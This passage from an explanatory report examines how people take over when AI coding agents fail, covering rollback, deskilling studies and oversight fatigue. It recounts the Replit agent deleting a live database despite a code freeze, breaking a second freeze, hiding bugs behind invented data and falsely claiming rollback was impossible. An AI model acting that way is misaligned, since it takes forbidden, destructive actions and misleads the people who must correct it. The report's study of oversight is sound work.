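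| Deleted customer records | It prevents further deletions | Restore a saved copy, if one exists |
| Paid refunds to the wrong people | It prevents further payments | Ask for the money back |
| Emailed every customer | Nothing for the emails already sent | Send a correction |

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent not to change anything (he called this a "code and action freeze"), but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

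Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message from the agent saying that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty. When he questioned it, the agent said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation came after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

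The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. He posted about the deletion on 18 July and announced the recovery on 19 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

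Lemkin's main difficulty was finding out what had happened, because the agent that caused the damage was also his main source of information about it. The pilots of Air France 447 had a similar problem when they lost their airspeed readings. Lemkin had some reason to doubt the agent's account, since he had already complained that it was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged it. To recover the data, he had to know that a rollback existed and try it against the agent's advice, but he didn't have to write any code.

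Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases addresses the main weakness, which was that the freeze existed only as an instruction. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce one.

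### Rollback as a safe stop

Replit's agent now saves checkpoints as it works. According to Replit, each one captures the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Neon, which supplies the databases, says a user can preview an old checkpoint before restoring it. The preview runs on a separate branch of the database, so changes made there don't affect the live data. Restoring everything to the same moment also avoids mismatches, such as old code that queries a table the agent has since renamed.

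A rollback is the closest thing in this work to a car's minimum-risk manoeuvre, because it works even if nobody has diagnosed the failure. It is better in one respect, since it returns a database to its state before the mistake, whereas a car that stops by itself may still be blocking a motorway lane.

However, a rollback also discards good work. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour and somebody notices the fault after six hours, restoring the whole database removes 240 real orders, which staff must then recover from other records. A rollback also cannot recall money or emails that have already been sent. It has a time limit, too. Replit's *Data recovery* offers seven days of history for live databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. A defect that miscalculates refunds might go unnoticed until the monthly accounts, by which time a seven-day history would no longer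 contain a correct copy. A backup also gives little protection if the agent has permission to delete it.

### Skills that programmers never learn

Some takeovers require a person to repair the code by hand. If Bainbridge is right, supervisors will lose this ability and newcomers will never acquire it. Researchers can find out what newcomers fail to learn by comparing people who learn a task with AI to people who learn it without AI.

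In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment with 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and a randomly assigned half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

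The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 people in it finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most when taking over faulty code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them unaided. They also sorted the AI users by how each had used the assistant.

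| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

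These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Only the overall comparison between the two halves was randomized.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objected that people were treating the trial as proof that AI makes users slower and dumber. The trial did not show that AI made them slower. It measured what they remembered after working for about an hour with a library they would not need again, under instructions to finish as fast as possible. The researchers did not test a coding agent, but they expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does because agents require even less participation.

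Larger studies usually can't settle the question. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), datasets with millions of records of AI use contain no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tried to overcome this by following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linking them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work cannot easily tell these two groups apart, so may not know who could take over.

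AI also lets people supervise work they could never do by hand. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 37% said they had taken on work they couldn't do before. Some said they learned new skills in the process, but the survey didn't test this.

### Skills that experienced doctors may lose

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI is a detector that marks possible growths on the screen, which makes it much simpler than an agent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the detector, the date of an examination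 determined whether it was switched on.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

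But other things changed besides the introduction of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have differed and the doctors may have been busier. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent looking. Even with the detector on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

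Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss in a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
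| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the inexperienced group's results were almost the same after AI as before it. They did not adjust for differences between the patients, who were older in the last period and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences tend to raise the detection rate, so they could have hidden a loss. The trial could also have missed a modest loss among the experienced doctors, since the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

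Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may have been looking less carefully because they had come to expect help, which is how Budzyń and colleagues themselves explain the result. A temporary lapse in attention can be as dangerous as a lost skill for someone who must take over without notice, but it calls for changes to the job rather than the practice that would restore a skill.

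Learning with AI doesn't necessarily prevent people from acquiring a skill either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with a detector later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors. A detector shows trainees where to look but they still have to examine the growth, whereas an assistant that writes a finished program lets them skip the exercise.

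### What expertise adds when an agent gets stuck

If better agents made human knowledge irrelevant, experts and beginners should do about equally well with them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tested this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, so an accountant who knew exactly what a program had to calculate could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

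A session counted as a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved, with firm evidence such as passing tests. Beginners reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, are the most like a takeover. Among these, 4% of beginners' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Beginners gave up before any code was written in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

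The comparison accounts for the type and value of the task, but it is partly circular. The model's expertise ratings were based partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. A user whose session went well could therefore look more expert, and a user who asked for tests was more likely to leave evidence of success. Anthropic also could not see whether the finished work was correct when it was used.

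Users in software occupations had verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, only slightly more than the 29% for other users. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, but a silent defect can pass as a success in a transcript. Knowing the subject may be enough to direct an agent and notice a wrong total, while finding the cause in the code still takes programming skill.

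### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must follow a long stream of actions while pursuing their own goals, so they approve actions quickly and practise the underlying work less, which makes them worse at judging what the agent does.

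Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that Bainbridge did not consider. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans over correct work. Such output is even harder to check, so the next approvals are less reliable. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

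Their evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and studies of AI use in other kinds of work, but no measurements of the same supervisors over months. The problem may also come from delegation rather than oversight, because delegating the work removes the practice, while a supervisor who predicts the result before looking at the agent's answer is still practising. One of their remedies preserves this practice by having people record their own decision before they see the agent's.

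Developers and employers can apply the other remedies. Developers can require explicit verification before consequential actions and group related changes so that a person reviews them together. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve. They can also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. Canaries might also keep reviewers in practice, much as frequent alarms did for Bainbridge's operators. According to the paper, however, employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff.

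Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that users seldom read explanations closely and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that ratings from inattentive users are a poor way to achieve it.

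### When better agents and checks are enough

Even if agents are imperfect, there is a case against relying on human rescue. The expected harm is *f* × *q* × *s*, where *f* is how often a person has to step in, *q* is the chance that they fail, and *s* is the damage when they do. Automatic tests and blocks reduce *f*, and rollback reduces *s*. If both become small enough, a high *q* is tolerable. Since Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, improving the classifier may do more good than training people.

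Some evidence suggests that *f* is falling. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. But people may have written much of that code, and new users may have brought different kinds of work. People also give better agents more work. If errors per action fall to a tenth while a company runs 20 times as many actions, total errors double.

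The case is strongest for work that a company can test automatically and undo completely, since neither safeguard depends on an alert person. It is weakest for irreversible actions that depend on facts the agent doesn't have, such as whether a shop has already promised a customer a refund by phone.

### Practical choices

| Measure | Purpose in a takeover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and rollback | Undo damage before anyone has diagnosed it | Worked in the Replit case, but a single recovery gives no success rate |
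| Readable work logs | Show what the agent did and why | A proposal with an invented example |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Prevent damage that nobody can undo | An experiment on one classifier; Replit's separated databases are a design change, not a test |
| Scheduled unaided practice | Preserve the ability to diagnose and repair | A proposal for agent supervisors, with indirect evidence from pilots |

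*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes a log that links each of an agent's actions to its stated reason and compares both with written design rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue. The agent queries the database directly, although the rules require all queries to go through a separate layer of code. The change works and passes the tests, but the log flags the broken rule. The paper calls for studies of whether such displays make reviewing easier. A log should also record the commands independently of the agent, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong, as the account from Lemkin's agent was.

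For irreversible actions, a limit enforced by software is safer than an instruction or another approval prompt. A company can give the agent a copy of the data and no password for the live database, or hold its payments for an hour so somebody can cancel them. However, the agent can then no longer finish some jobs alone. SaaStr also recommends recovery procedures that people have verified without relying on the AI. A team could rehearse one by restoring a copy of its database with the agent switched off.

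Mitchell and colleagues want people to do their underlying work regularly without AI, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this with pilots flying without the autopilot. For programmers, the results on debugging suggest that diagnosing unfamiliar faults is more useful practice than typing out routine code. Employers may find such practice hard to enforce. In an early pilot study for the Trio trial, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next one, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to make sure people worked unaided.
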